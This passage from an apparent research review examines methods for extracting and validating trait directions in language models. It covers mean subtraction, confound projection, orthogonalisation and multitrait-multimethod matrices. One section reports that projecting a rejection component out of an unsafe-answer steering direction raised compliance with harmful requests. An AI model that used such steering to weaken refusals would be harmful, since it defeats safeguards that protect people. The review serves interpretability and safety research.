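| 8 | -0.14 |
| 24 | -0.04 |
| 171 | -0.006 |

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) subtracts the mean of six emotions, which gives unrelated emotions an expected cosine of -0.20. This negative shift is negligible with 171 emotions, but with five traits it could easily be mistaken for evidence that the traits oppose each other.

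Leaving each trait out of the average it is compared with doesn't help, because the cosines stay the same. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares each of eight emotions with the mean of the other seven. The resulting vector points the same way as the one from subtracting the mean of all eight, and is exactly 8/7 times as long.

Subtracting the mean from a set of $k$ trait directions makes them add up to zero. If the resulting directions are equally long, their average cosine must be $-1/(k-1)$, whatever the traits are. Five traits that all had cosines of 0.5 with one another would have cosines of -0.25 afterwards, as would five unrelated traits, so the corrected cosines can't show whether a general factor existed.

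The same thing happens to the scores of fine-tuned variants. If $\delta$ is a variant's change in activations, its new score on trait $t$ is

$$V_t'\cdot\delta = V_t\cdot\delta - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V_j\cdot\delta$$

which is the old score minus the variant's average score. A variant that rises equally on every trait now scores zero on all of them. If the new scores vary equally, their average correlation across variants is also $-1/(k-1)$. A researcher studying which traits change together would find that some must appear to change in opposite directions.

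Psychologists know this problem from questionnaires that make people choose between statements, where a higher score on one trait requires a lower score on another. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* lists the consequences, including the same average correlation of $-1/(k-1)$. Another is that the trait scores' covariances with any outside measure must sum to zero, so even a behaviour that rises with every trait will seem to fall with some of them.

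Brain researchers have long disputed a similar correction, which removes the whole brain's average signal from each location. *Correcting for Blood Arrival Time in Global Mean Regression* explains that this mathematically forces some correlations between regions to be negative. According to *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression*, an influential 2005 study reported two brain networks with opposed activity but did not address this effect. Two papers examined the question in 2009 and gave opposite recommendations.

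Researchers who subtract the mean should therefore compare the resulting cosines with $-1/(k-1)$, not zero. They can avoid most of the artefact by estimating the mean from other traits. If they subtract the mean of 200 unrelated reference traits, the expected cosine between two unrelated traits is only 0.005. Subtracting this mean still removes any general factor that the reference traits contain. The mean of several placebo directions would be safer, since placebo directions are unlikely to contain such a factor.

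### Projecting out a known confound

If researchers have a direction for a confound, they can remove only that part of the trait direction. With $\hat u$ as the confound direction scaled to length 1,

$$V' = V - (V\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u$$

For several confounds, the columns of a matrix $U$ hold perpendicular directions that span them, and the formula becomes

$$V' = (I - UU^\top)\,V$$

In the worked example, removing the instruction-following axis changes the direction from (1.0, 0.8, 0.4) to (1.0, 0, 0.4) and raises its cosine with the trait from 0.75 to 0.93. A variant that moves only along the instruction-following axis then scores zero.

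The projection removes more of the trait the more the trait and the confound actually overlap. If their cosine is 0.3, even a perfect trait direction has a cosine of only 0.95 with the trait after the projection. If their cosine is 0.7, that figure falls to 0.71. Removing refusal from a harmlessness direction could therefore badly damage the direction. The projection may also leave some of the confound behind if one direction doesn't fully describe it, as with refusals that a model is instructed to give.

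Some researchers estimate the confounds from neutral text. Sofroniew and colleagues found that confounds unrelated to emotion sometimes affected activations along their emotion vectors. They ran the model on neutral transcripts, found the top principal components that together explained 50% of the variance, and projected them out. This reduced token-to-token fluctuations, but their qualitative findings were the same without this step.

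Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B with 205,200 new stories. The projection removed 18% of the squared length of the emotion vectors. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) used 250 neutral stories for the same purpose and then tested its vectors on 40 new stories per emotion. The correct emotion ranked 3.9 out of 23 on average, where chance would give 12. The vectors therefore distinguish emotions, but the test doesn't show that the projection helped, because it didn't include the original vectors for comparison.

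Projecting out the main components of neutral text is a poor way to remove the confounds in trait prompts. Those components describe how ordinary passages differ, for example in topic or format. Obedience to a trait prompt hardly varies in such text, so the projection will mostly miss it. The projection may also remove information the researcher wants to keep, and *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* warns that this could include information about sentiment. To remove the effect of instructions, researchers need a contrast that varies them, such as placebo prompts against no system prompt.

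### Finding the parts of a direction

A confound can also go unsuspected. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, developed a way to split a difference of means into parts. They paired each token's activation in the positive arm with the most similar activation in the negative arm and subtracted, which gave thousands of differences. They then trained a small sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each difference as a sum of a few components from a fixed list of 16. A typical difference used about four.

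The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with each component and had a judge model name the main concept the steering added to each answer. They measured consistency as the average similarity between these concepts across 128 requests. In seven of eight comparisons, the selected components were more consistent on average than the original direction. Part of this advantage came from selecting the best components, since the same selection also improved consistency for randomly chosen differences.

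One of the researchers' original directions contrasted unsafe answers with safe ones, but in both models it also had components associated with rejecting requests or calling them illegal. This may explain why steering with it hardly increased compliance with harmful requests. After the researchers projected out a rejection component, the compliance score at Qwen's middle layer rose from 0.057 to 0.352 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Llama, the score rose from 0.014 to 0.084 at the middle layer but did not clearly change at a later layer.

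Researchers could apply the same method to trait prompts and look for components that recur across traits. But a judge can name only components that visibly affect the text, so it might miss one that changes the projection without changing the answers. Hiramatsu and colleagues also claim only that their components have distinguishable effects when used for steering, not that they are perpendicular.

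### Making the traits perpendicular

Researchers sometimes remove all the overlap between traits without asking where it came from. The Gram–Schmidt method takes the directions in order and removes from each one its overlap with those already processed:

$$d_i' = d_i - \sum_{j<i}(d_i\cdot d_j')\,d_j'$$

It then scales each result to length 1. The first direction doesn't change at all, so the outcome depends on the order. Symmetric orthogonalisation, also called the Löwdin method, treats all the directions alike. If the rows of $D$ are the trait directions, it computes

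$$D' = (DD^\top)^{-1/2}D$$

If two directions have a cosine of 0.6, Gram–Schmidt leaves the first unchanged and rotates the second so that its cosine with the original is 0.8. The symmetric method rotates both, and each has a cosine of 0.95 with its original.

Perpendicular directions can still contain the confound that made them overlap. Suppose that half of each direction's squared length comes from a shared component $c$ and half from an unrelated specific part:

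$$v_a = \sqrt{0.5}\,c + \sqrt{0.5}\,s_a, \qquad v_b = \sqrt{0.5}\,c + \sqrt{0.5}\,s_b$$

The two directions have a cosine of 0.5. The symmetric method makes them perpendicular by subtracting some of $s_b$ from the first and some of $s_a$ from the second, which offsets the contribution of the shared component $c$ to their dot product. Each direction still has a cosine of 0.58 with $c$, down from 0.71.

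The trait scores can therefore remain correlated even though the new directions have a cosine of zero. If fine-tuned variants have a variance of 4 along $c$ and 1 along each specific part, the false correlation between the scores is 0.8 before the correction and 0.5 after it. Projecting out $c$ itself would reduce this correlation to zero in this example.

### Six versions of the Big Five directions

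*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* contains the most detailed test of orthogonalisation. Bhandari and colleagues compared the original Big Five directions in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B with five corrected sets, keeping the steering strength and everything else the same. The table gives the results of each correction for the Llama directions. The last column appears to be the cosine between each new direction and its original.

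| Correction | Largest remaining cosine | Signal retained |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening of the five directions | 0 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Gram–Schmidt | 0 | -1.00 to 0.63 |
| Projection only for pairs with cosines above 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.63 to 1.00 |
| Half-strength projection for the same pairs | 0.53 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Symmetric orthogonalisation | 0 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

The whitening was meant to be a mild correction, but it also made the directions perpendicular and kept as much signal as the symmetric method, so the two versions are practically the same.

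Bhandari and colleagues steered toward and away from each trait, and a judge model scored the answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. The target effect is the difference in the intended trait's score between steering toward it and steering away from it. The next table shows the target effect and the largest absolute change in any other trait, each averaged over the five steered traits.

| Directions | Llama: target | Llama: largest side effect | Ministral: target | Ministral: largest side effect |
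|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Half-strength projection | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Symmetric orthogonalisation | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Perpendicular directions changed other traits almost as much as the original ones did. In Llama, steering with the perpendicular agreeableness direction raised agreeableness by 3.7 points but also lowered neuroticism by 3.1. Small differences in the table mean little, because each underlying score seems to come from only eight to ten questionnaire items. Ministral's averages are lower partly because steering with any version hardly changed its neuroticism.

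A judge's preference for pleasant answers could explain many, but not all, of these side effects. Steering Llama toward conscientiousness with the perpendicular direction raised agreeableness by 2.6 points and lowered extraversion by 1.1.

Gram–Schmidt gave the strangest results. Steering Llama toward conscientiousness lowered conscientiousness by 3.0 points, and steering it toward extraversion lowered extraversion by 3.1. A reversed sign is a more likely explanation than the one Bhandari and colleagues give, which is the order in which the method processes the traits. A retained signal of -1.00 means that a direction became the exact opposite of its original. Gram–Schmidt can't do this, but the standard software routines for this calculation can return a direction with its sign reversed.

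Bhandari and colleagues also report that the corrections made the text less fluent. For openness, the fluency score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering toward the trait and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering away from it. For extraversion, it fell from 4.9 to 3.8 and from 4.3 to 3.6. They conclude that the corrections remove shared components that fluent writing depends on. However, openness lost about as much fluency with the partial projections as with the symmetric method, which removes more of the overlap and so should have reduced fluency more if removing the overlap caused the loss. The original scores also come from the group's previous paper, so some of the loss may come from other differences between the two studies.

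The results in that previous paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, seem to conflict with the later ones on the strength of steering. Bhandari and colleagues found there that strict orthogonality substantially weakened steering, so they corrected only pairs with cosines above 0.5. Openness and extraversion overlapped most, with a cosine of 0.68, while conscientiousness and extraversion had a cosine of only 0.04. The paper gives no figures for the loss in steering strength. The loss may have depended on the method, since symmetric orthogonalisation in the later experiment caused none in Llama and only a small one in Ministral.

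### Why steering doesn't settle the measurement question

Steering changes an activation at one layer, and every later layer processes the changed activation, so even a direction that measures only one trait can change other traits. These side effects therefore don't show that the corrected directions still measure several traits.

Suppose that two traits have the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that a later layer multiplies activations by

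$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Steering along (1, 0) doesn't change the second trait's projection at the steering layer. At the later layer, the change is (1, 0.5), so the second trait's projection has risen by half as much as the first's. The model may connect the traits, for example by writing more calmly when it is more agreeable. Changing the first direction to prevent this side effect would make it a worse measure of the first trait.

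Several studies report such effects in real models. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one refusal direction changed how strongly the activations aligned with another, although the two were perpendicular. The paper therefore proposes a stricter standard than perpendicularity, which requires that intervening on one direction not change the activations' cosine with the other throughout the network. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a related problem with steering several traits at different layers. Steering at an early layer shifts the activations at later ones, so the directions made for those layers may no longer match their traits.

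The overlap between two directions also depends on the layer. In *ORBIT*, the directions for the same pair of tones could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Making two directions perpendicular at the steering layer therefore doesn't keep them perpendicular in later layers.

Good steering results are no more conclusive, because a direction can steer well while containing a component that distorts its projections.

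*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that an activation's projections onto two perpendicular vectors can still depend on each other. For example, if all activations have length 1, an activation with a projection close to 1 on the first vector must have a projection close to 0 on the second. The projections can also be correlated if training usually moves a model along both vectors.

To test whether a correction improves measurement, researchers need variants that differ in only one trait or confound. They can then compare projections onto the original and corrected directions. A good correction would reduce the false changes in projection and keep the real one. Bhandari and colleagues measured the behaviour of steered models, so their experiment can't show whether any of the five corrections does this.

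## Testing whether a direction measures its trait

Researchers can check a trait direction by extracting the same trait with a different method and comparing the two directions. They also need to compare both with the directions for other traits, because two directions that agree with each other might also be similar to the directions for every other trait. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) addressed this problem for psychological tests by putting both kinds of comparison in one table.

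### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske call each test a "trait-method unit", because its scores depend on the trait and also on the way of measuring it. To separate the two, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and correlates every set of scores with every other. The resulting table has four kinds of cell:

| Trait | Method | Technical name | What the correlation reflects |
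|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | monotrait-monomethod | how repeatable the measurement is |
| Same | Different | monotrait-heteromethod | whether different methods agree about the trait |
| Different | Same | heterotrait-monomethod | any relation between the traits, plus the effect of the method |
| Different | Different | heterotrait-heteromethod | any relation between the traits, plus whatever the methods share |

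A valid measure should pass four comparisons:

1. The same trait measured by different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
2. This correlation should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods.
3. It should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of relationships whichever methods the researcher uses.

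Campbell and Fiske found that many published tests failed the third comparison. One study used interviews and a checklist of descriptive traits to measure 57 people's attitudes toward their father and their boss. The two attitudes correlated at .64 when both were measured by interview, which could suggest a general attitude toward authority. But the interview and checklist scores for the boss showed no agreement (a correlation of -.10), and the correlations between father and boss across the two methods were only .08 and .19. Campbell and Fiske concluded that there was no evidence of a general attitude.

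### A small matrix of trait directions

For trait directions, each way of extracting a direction counts as a method. A researcher might use opposed system prompts, have the model continue stories or dialogues about a character with the trait, or run the model on existing texts that people have graded for the trait. Cosines between directions can replace correlations.

Suppose a researcher extracts directions for sycophancy and humour from system prompts and from stories, and gets the following cosines. The numbers are invented, and those in brackets come from repeating the same extraction.

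| | Sycophancy, prompts | Humour, prompts | Sycophancy, stories | Humour, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, prompts | (0.98) | | | |
| Humour, prompts | 0.70 | (0.98) | | |
| Sycophancy, stories | 0.45 | 0.10 | (0.98) | |
| Humour, stories | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | (0.98) |

Directions for the same trait extracted with different methods have a cosine similarity of 0.45. This is higher than the 0.10 between different traits across methods, so the directions do contain something specific to each trait. But it is well below the 0.70 between different traits when both are extracted with system prompts. A prompt-based sycophancy direction is more similar to a prompt-based humour direction than to a sycophancy direction from another method, so the template affects the direction more than the trait does.

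If sycophancy and humour are unrelated, about 0.10 of a prompt-based direction's squared length is common to every direction in the table, about 0.60 comes from the system-prompt template, and at most 0.30 is left for the trait. A researcher who had only the prompt-based directions would see a cosine of 0.70 and might conclude that the two traits are closely related.

A strong template effect also limits how similar the directions from two methods can be. If the stories had also produced a cosine of 0.70 between the traits, the cosine between the two methods' directions for the same trait could not have exceeded 0.40.

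Noise is another possible reason for low agreement. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, criticise the original guidelines for relying on raw correlations, which mix real differences with measurement error. They estimate each trait from several indicators in order to remove the error. A simpler correction divides the agreement between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

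$$\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{0.98 \times 0.98}} \approx 0.46$$

The correction hardly changes the figure, so noise does not explain the low agreement in this example.

Two traits form only one pair, which is too few to test the fourth comparison, whereas ten traits form 45. Marsh and colleagues describe an index for this purpose, which correlates the relationships between traits from one method with those from another. It is useful for finding which traits are more closely related than others. If a shared component has the same size and sign in every direction, it raises all the cosines but leaves their order unchanged, so the pattern could still be right when the individual cosines are much too high.

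### Cosines compared with correlations across variants

A matrix of cosines describes only the directions, so a researcher who wants to test the trait scores of fine-tuned variants has to correlate the scores themselves. Those correlations depend on both the directions and how training moved the variants.

The table below uses the directions from the example, assuming that the variants have a variance of 1 along everything except the two template components and that all these movements are uncorrelated.

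| Variance along each template component | Same trait, different methods | Different traits, both from system prompts | Different traits, different methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

Scores from the same directions easily pass the third comparison if training never moves the variants along the template components, but fail badly if it moves them strongly along those components. A good result for one collection of variants therefore may not hold for variants trained differently.

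A correlation matrix can also include methods that produce no direction, such as questionnaires and ratings of behaviour. Contreras computed such a matrix across 25 models, comparing the new questionnaire with the BFI-44, an established Big Five questionnaire. Agreement between two questionnaires would be weak evidence about behaviour. With only 25 models, a correlation of .5 has a 95% confidence interval from about .13 to .75.

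Contreras took two precautions that would also help with trait directions. Contreras used human ratings as the main standard for behaviour, because judge models might share biases with the models they rate, and did not use judge models to rate models from their own provider. A similar precaution for trait directions would be to use different judges to filter the extraction answers and to rate the variants' behaviour.

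### Methods that share an instruction

Two methods can agree because they have the same confound. Suppose the researcher replaces the stories with system prompts that describe a character. Both methods now prompt the model to behave in an unusual way, which might raise every cosine between the two methods' directions by 0.20. The cosine between their directions for the same trait would then be 0.65 instead of 0.45, although neither direction contains more of the trait.

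Campbell and Fiske anticipated this problem. They point out that overlap between methods also raises the correlations between different traits, here from 0.10 to 0.30. The gap between the same-trait and different-trait correlations stays at 0.35, so they recommend judging validity by that gap.

The gap is reliable only if the confound affects all traits equally, which departure from the default does not. In the earlier invented example, this confound made up a quarter of the squared length of the impolite and calm directions, with opposite signs. If two instruction-based methods both had it, it would add 0.25 to the cosine for the same trait across methods and subtract 0.25 from the cosine between the two traits. The gap would grow by 0.50 without either direction measuring its trait any better. The relationships between traits would also look consistent across the two methods.

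To rule out effects of instructions, at least one method has to do without them:

| Method | Tells the model to show the trait? | Other likely confounds |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed system prompts | yes | tone, length, departure from the default |
| Worked examples before the question | no | style of the examples |
| Story or dialogue continuations | no | genre and type of character |
| Existing text graded for the trait | no | topic, length and the writer's style |
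| Fine-tuning on example answers | no | drift and the style of whoever wrote the answers |

None of these methods is free of confounds, but agreement between them is informative because their confounds differ.

Varying the level of a trait does not help if an instruction sets the level. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested eight trait vectors on system prompts that asked for a trait at one of five levels, with five prompts per level. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variance in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34% for hallucination.

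These figures show that scores on most of the vectors change with the amount of the trait a prompt requests. But a prompt for extreme toxicity also moves the model further from its default than a prompt for none, so a vector that mostly measures departure from the default could produce the same result. A stronger test would raise one trait at a time and check that the scores for the other seven stay the same.

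### The occupational-role study

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' study of six occupational roles comes closest to validating directions in this way. They asked whether each vector reliably represents its role before asking whether it steers the model.

The model answered the same 90 questions in every role, because a lawyer's vector might otherwise mostly represent legal topics. For each role, 15 questions came from its own field and 75 from the fields of other roles. The researchers made one vector from each set and gave the two equal weight in the average, so that the larger set would not dominate. They repeated the extraction 30 times for each role.

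The vectors were stable when the model's answers varied randomly from run to run. Repeated extractions of the same role had average cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.98 in Qwen and 0.91 to 0.97 in Llama, and every extraction was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's.

The roles were also separable. The hardest pair to separate was a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer and a professor of corporate law, who work in the same field. Their vectors had a cosine similarity of at most 0.66 in Qwen and 0.80 in Llama.

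The domain consistency test is a small multitrait-multimethod comparison, with the two sets of questions as the methods. The table gives average cosines between vectors from a role's own field and vectors from other fields.

| Model | Same role | Different roles | Same role, shared direction removed | Different roles, shared direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.70 | -0.11 |
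| Llama | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.54 | -0.07 |

The same role agreed across the two sets much better than different roles did. This was still true after the researchers removed the direction shared by all six roles, so the agreement doesn't come only from the effect of assigning any role. (Subtracting the mean of six vectors pushes the cosines between different roles below zero, as the previous section explained.)

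Llama's results were weaker. Its lawyer and law professor vectors had a cosine of 0.80, about as high as the 0.77 between vectors for the same role from different question sets. The comparison is rough because the 0.80 comes from vectors averaged over 30 extractions and both question sets. Llama's cashier vectors from other fields also matched the right role in only 20% of extractions at the same sampling temperature.

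Most of the study's tests concern reliability or one particular confound:

| Test | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Repeating the extraction | noise |
| Changing the sampling temperature | dependence on how random the answers are |
| Comparing similar roles | directions too alike to tell apart |
| Comparing the two sets of questions | effects of the question's topic |
| Dropping answers that name the role | effects of phrases such as "As a corporate M&A lawyer" |
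| Steering with a random vector | effects of disturbing the model in general |
| Scoring steered answers for all six roles | general changes in style |

Removing the answers that named the role mainly affected Llama, where they made up 20% to 28% of the extraction answers. The role averages recomputed without them had cosines of at least 0.945 with the originals, so naming the role contributed little to the averages.

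None of the tests removes the confound from the role prompt. Both sets of questions use a role prompt in one arm and the default prompt in the other, so the vectors can still reflect both following the role instruction and departing from the default. The shared direction may consist largely of these effects, and Sampedro Mazon and colleagues suggest comparing it with the Assistant Axis to find out.

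Steering had a much larger effect in Qwen than in Llama. In Qwen, adding a role vector raised the share of answers that fully expressed the role from 9.3% to 32.0%. The increase was specific to the intended role, since it was 24.7 percentage points larger than the average change for the other five. In Llama, steering raised the share by 7.0 points when the model always chose its most likely next token, and had no clear effect when it chose more randomly.

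Llama's weak steering does not show that its vectors are wrong. The researchers also made a vector for answering in French and added it the same way. At the best strength, 76.7% of Qwen's answers were in clean, coherent French, but none of Llama's were at any strength. The problem in Llama therefore isn't specific to roles, although its cause is unknown. Other researchers have steered the same Llama model with vectors from opposed prompts.

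*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that good steering doesn't prove that a vector measures its trait. Llama's results suggest that a vector that steers poorly may still measure its trait.

### Changing the type of prompt

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a workshop paper by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), first reported the comparison of seven prompt types that Braun describes. Directions for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 when extracted with different prompt types, but above 0.99 when the extraction was repeated with one type and 200 to 500 examples.

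Directions from similar methods agreed more closely. Three of the types fill in the answer and put an instruction, worked examples or both before the question, and their directions had cosines of 0.61 to 0.86 with one another.

The 36 behaviours and seven prompt types give 252 directions, enough for a large multitrait-multimethod matrix, but Braun and colleagues report cosines only between directions for the same behaviour. Without the cosines between directions for different behaviours, we can't tell whether a cosine of 0.4 is good or bad agreement. It would be good agreement if directions for different behaviours, extracted with the same type of prompt, had cosines near 0.1, and bad if they had cosines near 0.7.

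### Descriptions, dialogues and stories

Moskvoretskii and colleagues made a bigger change to the form of the text. They extracted an "evil" direction from the base version of OLMo-3-7B in three ways, none of which instructed the model to be evil. In one, the model continued a description of what a character called Alex would do. In another, it read example dialogues and then wrote Alex's next line in a new one. In the third, it read example stories and then continued a new one.

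The three "evil" vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another. Changing only the judge model that filtered the answers had a much smaller effect. For each version of "evil" and each of the other traits, the vectors from two judges had a cosine of at least 0.93.

The researchers steered the model with each vector and tested it on all three forms of text. The table gives the average rise in the judge's score for "evil", out of 100.

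| Vector made from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

All three vectors also worked on forms of text they weren't made from, but unequally, and the dialogue vector's effect on stories was not statistically significant. Every vector had its largest effect on dialogues, so the form of the test text mattered more than the form used to make the vector. The reverse was true in Apertus-8B, another open model. There, the vector made from each form of text had the largest effect on that form, and the dialogue vector scored only 5.3 on stories, compared with 21.3 for the story vector.

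The vectors may differ partly because they reflect different meanings of "evil". Steering with the description vector more often produced characters who attacked people for challenging them, while steering with the dialogue vector more often produced characters who used ideals to justify harm, and rarely produced sadistic ones. The filter could also contribute to the difference, because it kept 72% of the description pairs but only 28% of the story pairs and 14% of the dialogue pairs.

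Moskvoretskii and colleagues made this comparison for only one trait, which is the same gap as in the comparison of prompt types. If they also extracted humour vectors from stories and dialogues, they could check whether two "evil" vectors from different forms of text are more alike than an "evil" vector and a humour vector from the same form.

### Changing the character that shows the trait

A trait direction can also depend on the model's character during extraction. In *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, the vectors that changed with the model's persona also steered the model differently, and probes (simple classifiers that read a trait from activations) differed in how well they worked. The paper warns that directions extracted from the default assistant may become less accurate as a model moves away from that character, which is when monitoring matters most.

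The same may happen in a fine-tuned variant whose character has changed.

However, the differences between personas may be real rather than errors in measurement. Marsh and colleagues argue that the method is often worth studying in itself. In their main example, the "methods" are school subjects, and a student's interest in mathematics can really differ from their interest in biology. An assistant's assertiveness may likewise differ from a pirate's. The persona counts as a method if the researcher wants to measure assertiveness in general, but as part of the trait if they want to measure the assertiveness of an assistant.

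### Pass rates in a completed matrix

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a completed multitrait-multimethod matrix for language models that simulate users. The matrix uses scores instead of activation directions, but the results show how often a fairly successful set of measures passes the matrix's comparisons.

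Zhang and colleagues measured six traits: assertiveness, respectfulness, productiveness, emotional volatility, intellectual curiosity and creative imagination. Each simulated person filled in a questionnaire, chose between courses of action in 30 everyday situations, and answered 18 open questions, the only part that needed a judge model. One dataset had 75 well-known people and fictional characters, each described to four models in five ways, from a bare name to an explicit list of traits.

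For each combination of description and model, they correlated the 75 people's scores on the same trait between each pair of methods. Six traits and three pairs of methods gave 18 tests per combination, or 360 in all. The average correlation was .73.

| Comparison | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Same trait across methods is significantly above zero | 99% |
| It is higher than for different traits across methods | 79% |
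| It is higher than for different traits within one method | 71% |
| All three | 68% |

Almost a third of the tests failed at least one of the three comparisons, although a study that checked only whether the methods agreed would have reported near-perfect success. On two other datasets, where each simulated user was based on one real chatbot conversation, 75% and 63% of the tests passed all three comparisons.

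The failures were concentrated in a few traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, but creative imagination passed the comparison with other traits measured by the same method only 18% of the time. This may be partly because creative imagination and intellectual curiosity both belong to the Big Five trait openness. If two traits are really related, a high correlation between them isn't a measurement error. A researcher who builds such a matrix for trait directions should therefore include some pairs of traits that are very unlikely to be related.

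All three methods also used the same model and the same description of the person, so their answers may share a response style. For the well-known people, Zhang and colleagues could compare the answers with personality votes from members of a website. The situation choices correlated at .80 with the questionnaire but only .57 with the votes, and the open answers correlated at .71 with the questionnaire and .52 with the votes. A shared response style could explain this gap by raising the correlations among the model's own answers, but the votes are also noisy and describe broader traits, which would lower their correlations. Zhang and colleagues could not separate these explanations, so they treat agreement between the methods as evidence that a simulated person is consistent, not that the simulation is accurate.
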